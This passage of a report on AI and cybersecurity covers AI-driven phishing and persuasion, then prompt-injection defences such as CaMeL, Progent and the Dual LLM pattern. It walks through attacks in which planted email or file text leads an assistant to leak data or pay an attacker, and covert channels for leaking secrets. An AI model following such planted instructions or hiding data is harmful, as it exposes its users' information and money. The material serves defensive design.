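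People can also trust an answer too much because of its form. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate. A wrong explanation of a security alert can be as fluent as a correct one.

### Convincing messages, voices and conversations

A careful expert could have found the hidden defects by testing the code, but it is less clear what a careful employee could find wrong with a well-written phishing email. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or opening something harmful, and spear phishing uses details about a particular person to seem genuine.

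In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-generated phishing emails on 108 older volunteers and deceived 11 percent of them. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 9,000 people at a university, which found that AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university were as effective as emails by communications professionals. On this evidence, AI makes a criminal who writes badly or doesn't speak the victim's language about as effective as a skilled writer, but not more effective.

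Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court someone online and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division they mapped in detail, 87 percent of staff did the early work of finding victims and gaining their trust, mostly by text message.

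Gressel and colleagues then had 22 participants chat for a week with two partners. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was an LLM. They reported trusting the LLM more, and 46 percent did what it asked, compared with 18 percent for the human partner. The gap is only about six people, so the result needs repeating. Three widely used content filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because a friendly message looks harmless on its own. A human moderator reading one message at a time would have the same difficulty.

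Voices are also unreliable evidence of identity. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. Brief training may not help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at recognising it. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, did not find that people judge cloned voices to be more human than real ones, an effect earlier research had found for some AI-generated faces.

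Criminals already use synthetic images too. Some romance scammers use altered video in the rare cases where a victim insists on a video call. Help Net Security reports that suspected North Korean hackers posed as recruiters to get into cryptocurrency companies. Investigators confirmed that the recruiters' photographs were AI-generated because the images carried SynthID, a watermark that software can read but that the targets would have had little chance of noticing by eye.

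AI can also be better than people at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, shifted people's agreement with a political position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

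The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can supply and how quickly. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

These conversations were about politics and charity, and changing an opinion is easier than getting an employee to hand over a password. But a person who asks an agent to justify a risky action is also in a text conversation with a system that can produce arguments faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated check so that the agent cannot talk the check into a bad decision. Human approvers usually read those explanations and may have little other information.

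### False exploits and false reports

Defenders also have to check claims from people on their own side. The hundreds of non-working exploits that followed the PHP patches are one example, and others had circulated before the patches, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. Nobody could safely ignore them, because a working exploit would have been an emergency for millions of websites.

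Producing a plausible exploit with an LLM takes little effort, but testing one means building a server with the right version and settings and working out why the attack fails. At an hour each, 300 exploits would take 300 hours to test. Security companies can share their results so that not every team has to repeat the tests, but someone still has to run them, possibly while attacks are under way.

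Experts made mistakes under this pressure. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that the security company Sophos announced a successful break-in at a customer, then withdrew the claim on 22 October after analysis showed only scanning and failed attempts. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that teams using external scans to check whether they were safe got both false alarms and false reassurance. Three weeks after the patch, with few confirmed break-ins, some experts thought people had overestimated the threat.

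Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, face similar work. Salerno and colleagues cite research on developers' complaints about "AI slop", including the burden of reviewing poor AI-generated contributions. The arithmetic of false alarms also applies to bug reports. If a maintainer receives 40 reports of security flaws in a month, two of them genuine, and spends an hour reading each, finding those two takes a full working week. Skimming would save most of that time, but the maintainer may then reject a genuine report because it resembles the others.

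Maintainers can't safely ignore the flood of reports, because real flaws are increasing too. Google found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Maintainers can misjudge a real problem even when they aren't flooded with false reports. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying flaw for two years but, according to Tom's Hardware, did not at first consider it concerning.

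### What people still do well

Human researchers also established which attacks were real in the confusion over PHP. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, examined traffic that his decoy servers had recorded. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that he could show attackers had obtained usable data from a server's memory and then run their own code. A crash followed by a suspicious program would have been weaker evidence. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who writes as MalwareTech, confirmed the finding. Karimi had set up the decoys to make an attack easy, so his evidence proved that the method worked but not that it had worked against ordinary websites.

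Investigators also reconstructed the AI-run intrusion at DIVD in detail. People are better suited to this work than to watching alerts, because investigators have a specific question, records they can return to and no need to decide within minutes. The organisation must have kept those records somewhere the intruder couldn't alter them.

People can also choose what is worth investigating. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted by ITPro, says the researchers who found the PHP flaws used an AI model, but that a human decided where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004.

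Users of AI agents are more critical when they can judge what they are asked to approve. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous, but users could judge them because they knew what they wanted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners did, and also interrupted it more often. They may have been saving their attention for when the agent seemed to be going wrong. Interrupting works for mistakes that a user can see and reverse, but a deleted database or a stolen file may be impossible to recover by then.

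## Limiting the harm an unpredictable AI system can do

People who supervise AI agents approve too much, and models trained to resist manipulation sometimes fail. A company can also limit beforehand what an agent can do. A shop owner who doesn't know whether a new cashier is honest can keep the safe's combination from him. Computer security has long used limits of this kind, and they don't depend on predicting how anyone will behave.

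### Why an agent's behaviour is hard to predict

An LLM's output is partly random because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token and the software usually picks one by chance. Small chances of deviating from the expected action add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of taking the expected action at each of 50 independent steps, it has only about a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of doing so at every step. A developer can remove most of this randomness by having the software always choose the most likely token.

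That would not remove the model's sensitivity to wording. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that two requests with the same meaning can lead an agent to different decisions. Tools that do the same job may also return results in different formats, which can change what the agent does next. A company that has tested its assistant only on "send the invoice" therefore can't assume it will respond the same way to "get the invoice over to them".

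The model is also hard to predict because nobody can reliably work out from its weights what it will do with an input it has never received, even with fixed wording and no randomness. It may contain a backdoor that only a particular input triggers.

Finally, an agent's possible actions are open-ended because it can combine its tools in ways its owner never considered. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tidies a user's files with just two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Both seem harmless, but a planted instruction could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

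Fixing any one of these problems inside the model would leave the others. A limit outside the model works against all four, because an agent can affect the world only through its tools, and a tool call has a fixed form that ordinary software can check. For example, if a payment tool has a €500 limit and the agent tries to pay €5,000, a program compares the two numbers and blocks the payment. It does this whether the request came from a random choice, an odd phrase, a backdoor or an instruction in a stranger's email.

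A €500 limit on each payment protects the account only if the agent has no other way to pay and the tool also has a daily limit. Without a daily limit, the agent could still empty the account by making repeated payments.

### Lowering privileges to match the text

David C of the NCSC advises designers to rely more on safeguards like this than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A firm would not let a stranger search its files, so an LLM reading a stranger's email should not be able to search them either.

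This goes further than least privilege, because the permissions depend on whose text the program has read as well as on its job. An LLM that has read text from n people should keep only the permissions that all of them have:

permissions = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

where P₁ is the set of things the first person may do, and so on. If a colleague may open the project files and a stranger may open nothing, an LLM that has read emails from both may open nothing. An assistant built on a single LLM could do very little under this rule, since one email from a stranger would leave it unable to use its tools. Designers can avoid this by dividing the work between two LLMs.

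### One malicious email, three designs

Suppose Marta runs a building firm, and her AI assistant can read her email, look up files and send messages. She asks it to find the surveyor's address in the latest email about the roof and send him the roof drawings, but that email is from an attacker.

If the assistant is a single LLM with full access, it reads Marta's request and the attacker's email together. The attacker could use the email to tell it to find the firm's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that an attacker could have such an assistant delete important messages, or ask a colleague in the user's name to approve something risky. In the worst case, the attacker can do anything the assistant's tools allow.

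Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the privileges between two LLMs. A privileged LLM receives Marta's request and can use the tools, but it never receives the text of the email. A quarantined LLM reads the email but has no tools. It stores the address it finds under a name such as "address 1", and the privileged LLM can tell the mail program to use "address 1" without receiving the address itself. The attacker can no longer start a search for bank statements. But the email can still make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send him the roof drawings. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the developers of CaMeL with finding this flaw.

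Their solution was to track where each piece of data came from. The address came from an email that anyone could have sent, so the software will send the drawings there only if the address is already among Marta's trusted contacts or she approves it.

| What the attacker wants | Full access | Split privileges | Split privileges with tracked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| To receive the bank statements | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
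| To have other emails deleted | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| To receive the roof drawings | Possible | Possible | Blocked unless Marta approves |
| To mislead Marta when she asks for a summary of the email | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last attack works in every design because it doesn't need the system to use a tool. Marta asked what the email said, so the answer she gets is based on text the attacker wrote.

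### CaMeL step by step

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It would handle Marta's request as follows.

1. The privileged LLM receives her request and a description of the tools, but none of her email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the plan might be:

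```
mail = latest_email(topic="roof")
address = quarantined_llm("surveyor's address", mail)
drawings = find_file("roof drawings")
send_message(to=address, attachment=drawings)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result under the name on the left and does not show it to the privileged LLM.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined LLM, which has no tools and must reply with something in the form of an email address.
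4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities. A value made from other values inherits their labels, so the address is as untrusted as the email.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that somebody wrote in advance. The policy receives the planned action and the labels, then allows or refuses it.

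The attacker's email arrives after the privileged LLM has written the plan. If the plan contains a choice, such as sending one file or another depending on what the email requests, the email can affect which option the interpreter takes, but it cannot add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional security for the property that a program can follow only the paths its designers allowed.

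The plan and the labels stop different attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines 144 combinations of a banking task and a planted instruction. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within a legitimate plan, for example by changing the recipient of a payment the user had requested. Stopping these attacks also requires checking the data.

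The design can also protect Marta's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined LLM can be a small model on her own computer. The company that runs the more powerful privileged LLM would then never receive her email.

### The tasks CaMeL loses

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in many tests of prompt injection. Other researchers have since reported lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the system the paper proposes completed 59. When Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks, CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with its policies switched on, about half its success rate with them off. In adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL resisted attacks best but completed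 the fewest ordinary tasks on four of five models.

These results depend on the model, the policies and how well the researchers adapted CaMeL to their tests. All three teams also compared it with their own systems. Still, they agree that CaMeL is very hard to attack successfully and often fails to complete its tasks.

Many of the lost tasks require untrusted text to supply a sensitive detail. If Marta asks her assistant to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, but a strict policy blocks payments to account numbers taken from outside documents. Garby and colleagues cite the developers of another system, TypeGuard, who found that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Some of CaMeL's measured loss of usefulness therefore comes from refusing to do things that really were risky.

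CaMeL also performs poorly when it can't plan the whole task at the start. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0 percent on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, and suggests that CaMeL's structure can't handle conversations that go beyond the first request. Operating a desktop computer is similarly difficult because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for desktop tasks averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo.

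Checking data may do more harm than good when a fixed plan already stops nearly every attack. *SPA* (2026) tested a different planning agent. Without data checks, the agent completed 53 percent of ordinary tasks and let through only 4 of 949 attacks. Adding the checks stopped those four attacks but reduced the completion rate to 29 percent. All four attacks were in banking tasks, so a bank might accept this reduction, but a user who only wants help with travel plans probably would not.

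Allowing explicit exceptions can recover some of the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can explicitly mark a particular value as trusted, such as the account number on a bill. An auditor can find every such exception in the plan. On the banking tasks, the agent was about twice as useful as CaMeL with its policies on, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that instead asks a person to approve only actions that fail a policy check. The person is interrupted less often but still has to recognise a bad request.

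### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Many companies don't need an assistant that can do almost anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current LLMs, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

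| Design | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Text in the results has no effect, but a malicious user can still choose any listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The LLM fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change details such as the body of an email |
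| Map-reduce | A separate LLM reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged LLM handles untrusted results only by name | Falsify those results |
| Code, then execute | The LLM writes a program before any untrusted text arrives, as in CaMeL | Alter the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the LLM writes its reply | Influence the reply through any other text that remains |

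A furniture shop's chatbot could use an action selector that only lets it give customers a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. A hidden instruction in a product review couldn't affect the chatbot, because the LLM would never receive the review. But the chatbot also couldn't answer a question that nobody had planned for.

Map-reduce suits the recruiter from the earlier example, whose candidate hid an instruction in his CV. A separate LLM could read each CV and return only a score from 1 to 10. The hidden instruction might still raise that candidate's own score, so the recruiter may interview the wrong person, but it could not lower a rival's score or make the system email him the whole list of applicants.

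Context minimisation protects an AI system against manipulation by its user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into offering a large discount. The software first converts the request into a database search for current offers. It then deletes the customer's message, so the LLM that writes the reply receives the offers without the attempted trick.

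### Permissions that change during a task

A fixed plan is too rigid for some jobs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At the start, the agent needs permission only to find that email. Alice's email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now also needs permission to read those messages and post the summary. But one of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox.

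Their system, Progent, puts a checker between the agent and its tools. An LLM writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, such as "search only for emails from Alice with this subject". The checker blocks any call that the rules do not allow. As the agent learns more, the LLM may propose new rules, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares them with the old ones. If A is the set of tool calls that a set of rules allows, the new rules take effect automatically when

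A(new) ⊆ A(old)

which means that they allow nothing the old rules would have blocked. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen beforehand. Permission to post to Slack would need approval, and restricting the posts to the user's own account afterwards would not. If the attacker's message tricks the LLM into proposing permission to email a stranger, the solver detects the expansion and the checker holds it for approval.

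Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having it approve every expansion automatically. Only 6 percent of rule changes were expansions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker later reached a 7.7 percent success rate against Progent on a weaker model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not block false or harmful text in the agent's answers.

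Other designs check the whole plan before it starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to do this. In its example, an agent helps a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If CaMeL's plan leaves out the approval, the interpreter detects the omission only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the privileged LLM, which can add the missing step.

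CaMeLoT can also enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens. A check on single actions can't easily do this, because no single action breaks the rule. But CaMeLoT simplifies the plan to make the search manageable, for example by assuming that a loop might repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan.

### Isolation, credentials, networks and logs

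Designers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for an agent that writes Python code to analyse a company's sales, since planted text might lead it to write code that damages other systems. They judge that a sandbox doesn't make the agent any less useful. But the agent can still reveal confidential sales figures in the charts it produces.

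An agent's credentials determine what it can do outside the sandbox. An agent that summarises sales needs an account that can read the sales records but not change them. For a shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having customers log in with their own credentials before the chatbot processes a return. If a customer then tricks the chatbot into trying to return someone else's order, the shop's existing access checks will block it. This applies the rule David C quotes. Credentials should also expire when the job ends. The key that Barracuda gave its AI supplier was still valid when someone hacked the supplier.

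Network restrictions limit where stolen data can go. If the sales agent can connect only to the company's database, it cannot send records directly to an attacker's server. The list of permitted destinations must be short and contain only trustworthy entries. Researchers have got data out of Copilot through other Microsoft services, such as Teams, even though browsers could load images only from certain places.

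Tallam and Miller point out that these measures don't prevent misuse of a permitted function. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can send confidential data in an ordinary-looking email. They recommend combining CaMeL with a sandbox, so that CaMeL checks the content of each action and the sandbox confines malicious code.

Logging helps the organisation find out what happened and repair the damage, though it doesn't block anything. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the LLM's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker usually needs several attempts to find wording that works. If Marta's assistant tries three times in a morning to send drawings to an unknown address, someone may be testing it. The logs will contain her private email, so they need protection too.

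### The confinement problem

Isolating a program takes more than building strong walls around it, as the computer scientist Butler Lampson explained in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how someone could let another person's program work on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data on.

Suppose a company uses an outside program to calculate its taxes. The program might leak the company's accounts by saving a copy where its author can read it, or by hiding figures in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson called a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication. For example, it could keep the computer busy for a second to signal a 1 and leave it idle for a second to signal a 0. Anyone else using the machine could read the message from how fast their own programs ran.

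AI agents have all these routes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated through a shared board. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that hides confidential information in an ordinary reply using invisible characters, which even a user who checked the reply carefully could miss.

Tallam and Miller give examples of covert channels in CaMeL. If a program fetches a harmless web page a number of times that depends on a secret, the page's owner can learn the secret by counting the visits. A program can also reveal information by how long it takes or by whether it stops with an error.

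A channel that carries very little information can still leak a secret if a program can use it repeatedly. Garby and colleagues describe such a weakness in how CaMeL retries a failed plan. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data, so each attempt may reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that data. Fourteen such answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values, so a program could reveal a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values, in 14 attempts.

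CaMeL's method of labelling data has another leak. A secret can determine whether the interpreter runs a line of the program. If the interpreter skips the line, CaMeL does not label the variable that the line would have changed. The variable still appears public, but its unchanged value reveals something about the secret.

An attacker would struggle to use either leak through an email, because the privileged LLM writes the plan before the email arrives, and the plan would already have to contain the right kind of program. The leaks are more serious if the user has pasted a stranger's text into the request, or if the privileged LLM has a backdoor.

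Designers can close some of these channels. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting how often a loop can repeat and making sensitive operations always take the same amount of time. Garby and colleagues created a programming language, LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof that labels follow the data everywhere, but the proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. An agent must produce some output to be useful, so some channels will remain, and designers have to consider how much information each one could carry and who could read it.

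### When the limits are in the wrong place

An AI system can do harm using only the actions it is permitted to take. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, a user asked it to read a file and make the payment described there. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent paid it, following the user's instructions at every step. The software could have blocked the attacks only by refusing all payments based on files, including honest ones. CaMeL's original evaluation included a successful attack of the same kind, which its developers considered outside its threat model.

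Marta's assistant has a similar weakness. If she asks it to send a colleague a summary of a supplier's email, a policy that checks only recipients will allow the message because the colleague is trusted. But the supplier could have put a false delivery date in the email, or a request to approve an invoice, and the colleague will think the request comes from Marta.

A plan can also give away too much control. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies and told it to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged LLM wrote a program that could use any tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file could choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way, even though the quarantined LLM still had no tools.

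Limits on individual agents may not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no extra policies. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinator got the applications from a database agent and put the summary into a written request to a messaging agent. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent treated it as data, but the messaging agent treated the coordinator's whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to the attacker as well as to the colleague.

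They fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, so that text from the database remains data when it reaches the next agent. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with the extra protection, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

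All of these systems also depend on someone writing the right policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify their policies and keep them up to date. Willison writes that he has trouble thinking through such rules himself, even after two decades of working on application security. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. An LLM can write the policies instead, which saves work, but it also makes mistakes. In one set of tests, most of Progent's remaining failures occurred when the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to a legitimate tool's. Shi and colleagues think that a person without prior knowledge of which tools to trust would also struggle to tell them apart.

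A mistake in a policy is easier to correct than a flaw in a model's weights. The owner can read the policy, change it and test it, and the software will then apply the new version every time.

### Risks an organisation cannot accept

Some risk of prompt injection will remain, so David C warns against products that claim to stop it and prefers suppliers who can explain how they make it less likely or less damaging. Designers should start by imagining that an attacker directly controls every tool the LLM can use. They can then work out what the attacker could still do despite the safeguards outside the model.

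For Marta, a successful attack might mean misleading summaries and an occasional false sentence in an email to a colleague. A building firm could reasonably accept that in exchange for the time the assistant saves. The harm would be much worse at a hospital that wanted an LLM to read referral letters and set drug doses. A maximum dose would prevent the most extreme errors, but a dose within the limit can still be wrong for a particular patient. If the hospital can't accept even a rare successful attack, David C's advice is that this may not be a good use for an LLM.

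## Defence that needs no quick reaction, and defence run by AI

A €500 payment limit works however fast an AI agent tries to spend, because nobody has to notice the payment and stop it. Owners of ordinary networks can set similar limits on intruders. In September 2026 MalwareTech argued that such limits are the best answer to fast attacks and that none of them requires AI. Many security companies instead propose using AI to detect and stop attackers as fast as they act.

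Defenders can respond faster by cutting the time they take to notice an attack, decide what to do and act. Prevention removes a step the attacker needs, so attacking faster no longer helps. MalwareTech thinks many organisations have neglected prevention and depend on a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for intrusions, when it should be the last line of defence.

### Removing the attacker's next step

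Suppose a criminal who wants to encrypt a town council's files and demand a ransom lures a clerk to a fake login page, where she types her password. With a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, she would have no password to type. Her device would hold a secret key and use it to sign a random challenge from the website, together with the site's address. A signature made for the fake address doesn't work at the real one, so the login is safe even if the page fools her. Passkeys protect only the login, though, and at DIVD the intruder took over a session after the administrator had logged in.

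If the criminal gets into the clerk's computer another way, he will probably want to run his own programs on it. Under default-deny execution, a computer runs only approved programs. Antivirus software has to recognise a program as harmful before blocking it, but an approved list blocks any program that isn't on it, including one that an AI agent wrote a minute ago. The list has to cover scripts too. The agent at DIVD wrote 990 of them, and a server that checks only the program that runs scripts might run them all. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec recommends default-deny, which organisations can set up before they know about a vulnerability. He advises them to measure how quickly they can limit the harm from an exploit, rather than how quickly they patch.

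The criminal now needs a more powerful account. MalwareTech gives the example of a support technician who has connected remotely to an employee's computer. Windows may keep a scrambled form of the technician's password in memory, and many systems accept the scrambled form in place of the password. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps it in a separate area that intruders can't reach. Another feature, LAPS, gives each computer its own administrator password, so a password stolen from one doesn't work on the others. The council can also forbid its most powerful accounts from logging in to staff computers.

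Next the attacker has to reach the file servers. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. The clerk's computer needs to reach the mail server and the accounts system, but it rarely needs to contact another clerk's computer. If the network blocks those connections, a worm that spreads directly between staff computers can't spread beyond the first one it infects.

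Finally, he encrypts whatever he can reach. An offline backup is a copy that the council keeps disconnected from the network, so no command he sends can damage it. The council can use it to restore its files without paying a ransom. But a backup doesn't keep stolen files secret, and restoring everything may take days, or fail if nobody has practised it.

These barriers stop more intruders when combined. If four barriers each stopped 70 percent of intruders and failed independently, only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent, would get past all four. But real barriers often fail together, because an intruder who gains control of the whole Windows network may be able to change both the approved list and the rules for traffic. A disconnected backup is valuable partly because an intruder with that control still can't reach it.

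Memory-safe programming languages remove a kind of flaw that lets attackers in. If a program in C reserves space for 32 characters and receives 40, it may write the extra eight over other data, which may let an attacker run their own code. Languages such as Rust and Java normally prevent this overwriting. By November, Anthropic (2026) had listed about 95 flaws with public reference numbers that its models had found in open-source software, and about two-thirds of them were memory errors. The share may be lower in software generally, since many of the listed projects use C. Memory safety would not have prevented the React flaw, because JavaScript already rules out memory errors of this kind.

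Most of this advice is years old, which supports MalwareTech's claim that it needs no AI but also suggests that organisations find it hard to follow. MalwareTech acknowledges that executives often see this work as slow, expensive and disruptive. The council would have to list every program its staff use and every connection its systems need, and a mistake could stop somebody from paying housing benefit. Prevention still depends on people, but they can do the work before an attack and have time to correct their mistakes.

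### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every input, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the central program that controls what memory and equipment a computer's other programs may use. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof in 2009.

They wrote a specification, in a precise logical language, of what each kernel operation may do. They then proved that

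B(code) ⊆ B(specification)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours. The C code can therefore never do anything that the specification doesn't allow. The proof takes the kernel's operations one at a time and shows that if the code and the specification start in matching states, they also finish in matching states. A computer program checked every step, so nobody has to trust that people followed a very long argument correctly. The proof rules out, for example, the memory error in which 40 characters overflow a space for 32.

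Researchers later proved that seL4 can keep programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had professional hackers test this on an unmanned helicopter whose computer ran seL4. The hackers started with control of a less important program but could not use it to take over the critical ones.

A proof covers only what the specification states, and it depends on assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of unverified code worked correctly. The proof about reading data does not rule out covert channels based on timing, such as the busy and idle seconds in Lampson's example. A specification can also leave out what matters most. Suppose a program provably lets only administrators delete records. If an intruder takes over an administrator's session and deletes every record, the program has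 still met its specification.

Proofs also take a lot of work. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools. At the same rate, verifying 54 million lines would take about 124,000 person-years, and larger programs are usually harder to verify per line. Formal verification therefore suits a small component that everything else depends on, such as the one that keeps a helicopter's programs apart. The National Academies list formal verification among the tasks that AI may eventually help defenders perform continuously.

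### AI systems that find and patch flaws

An AI system can search much larger programs for flaws and repair them one at a time, though it can't show that it has found them all. DARPA tested this in a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams had to find and patch flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, and the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

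The systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws and patched 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. Early reports gave lower percentages because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws. The systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The totals combine seven systems, so an organisation that used only one of them would probably find fewer flaws.

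The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. The sample is small, but it suggests that success on planted flaws doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

Google has AI tools for finding software flaws and for fixing them. In 2025 it reported that its Big Sleep system had found a flaw in the database software SQLite that attackers already knew about and might soon have used. In October of that year it reported that another system, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google's researchers reviewed each fix before submitting it. These results are over a year old and may understate what the tools can do now.

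Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. Since April 2026, selected companies have used Claude Mythos models to search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic has searched open-source projects. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the companies found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because only some of the companies answered its survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches so far for a combined total of more than 135,000 flaws, or about 7 percent.

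### Where findings wait for people

One of the flaws Anthropic found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge certificates, which would let a criminal run a fake banking website that looked completely legitimate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what normally happens to such a finding:

1. The model reports a possible flaw and estimates how serious it is.
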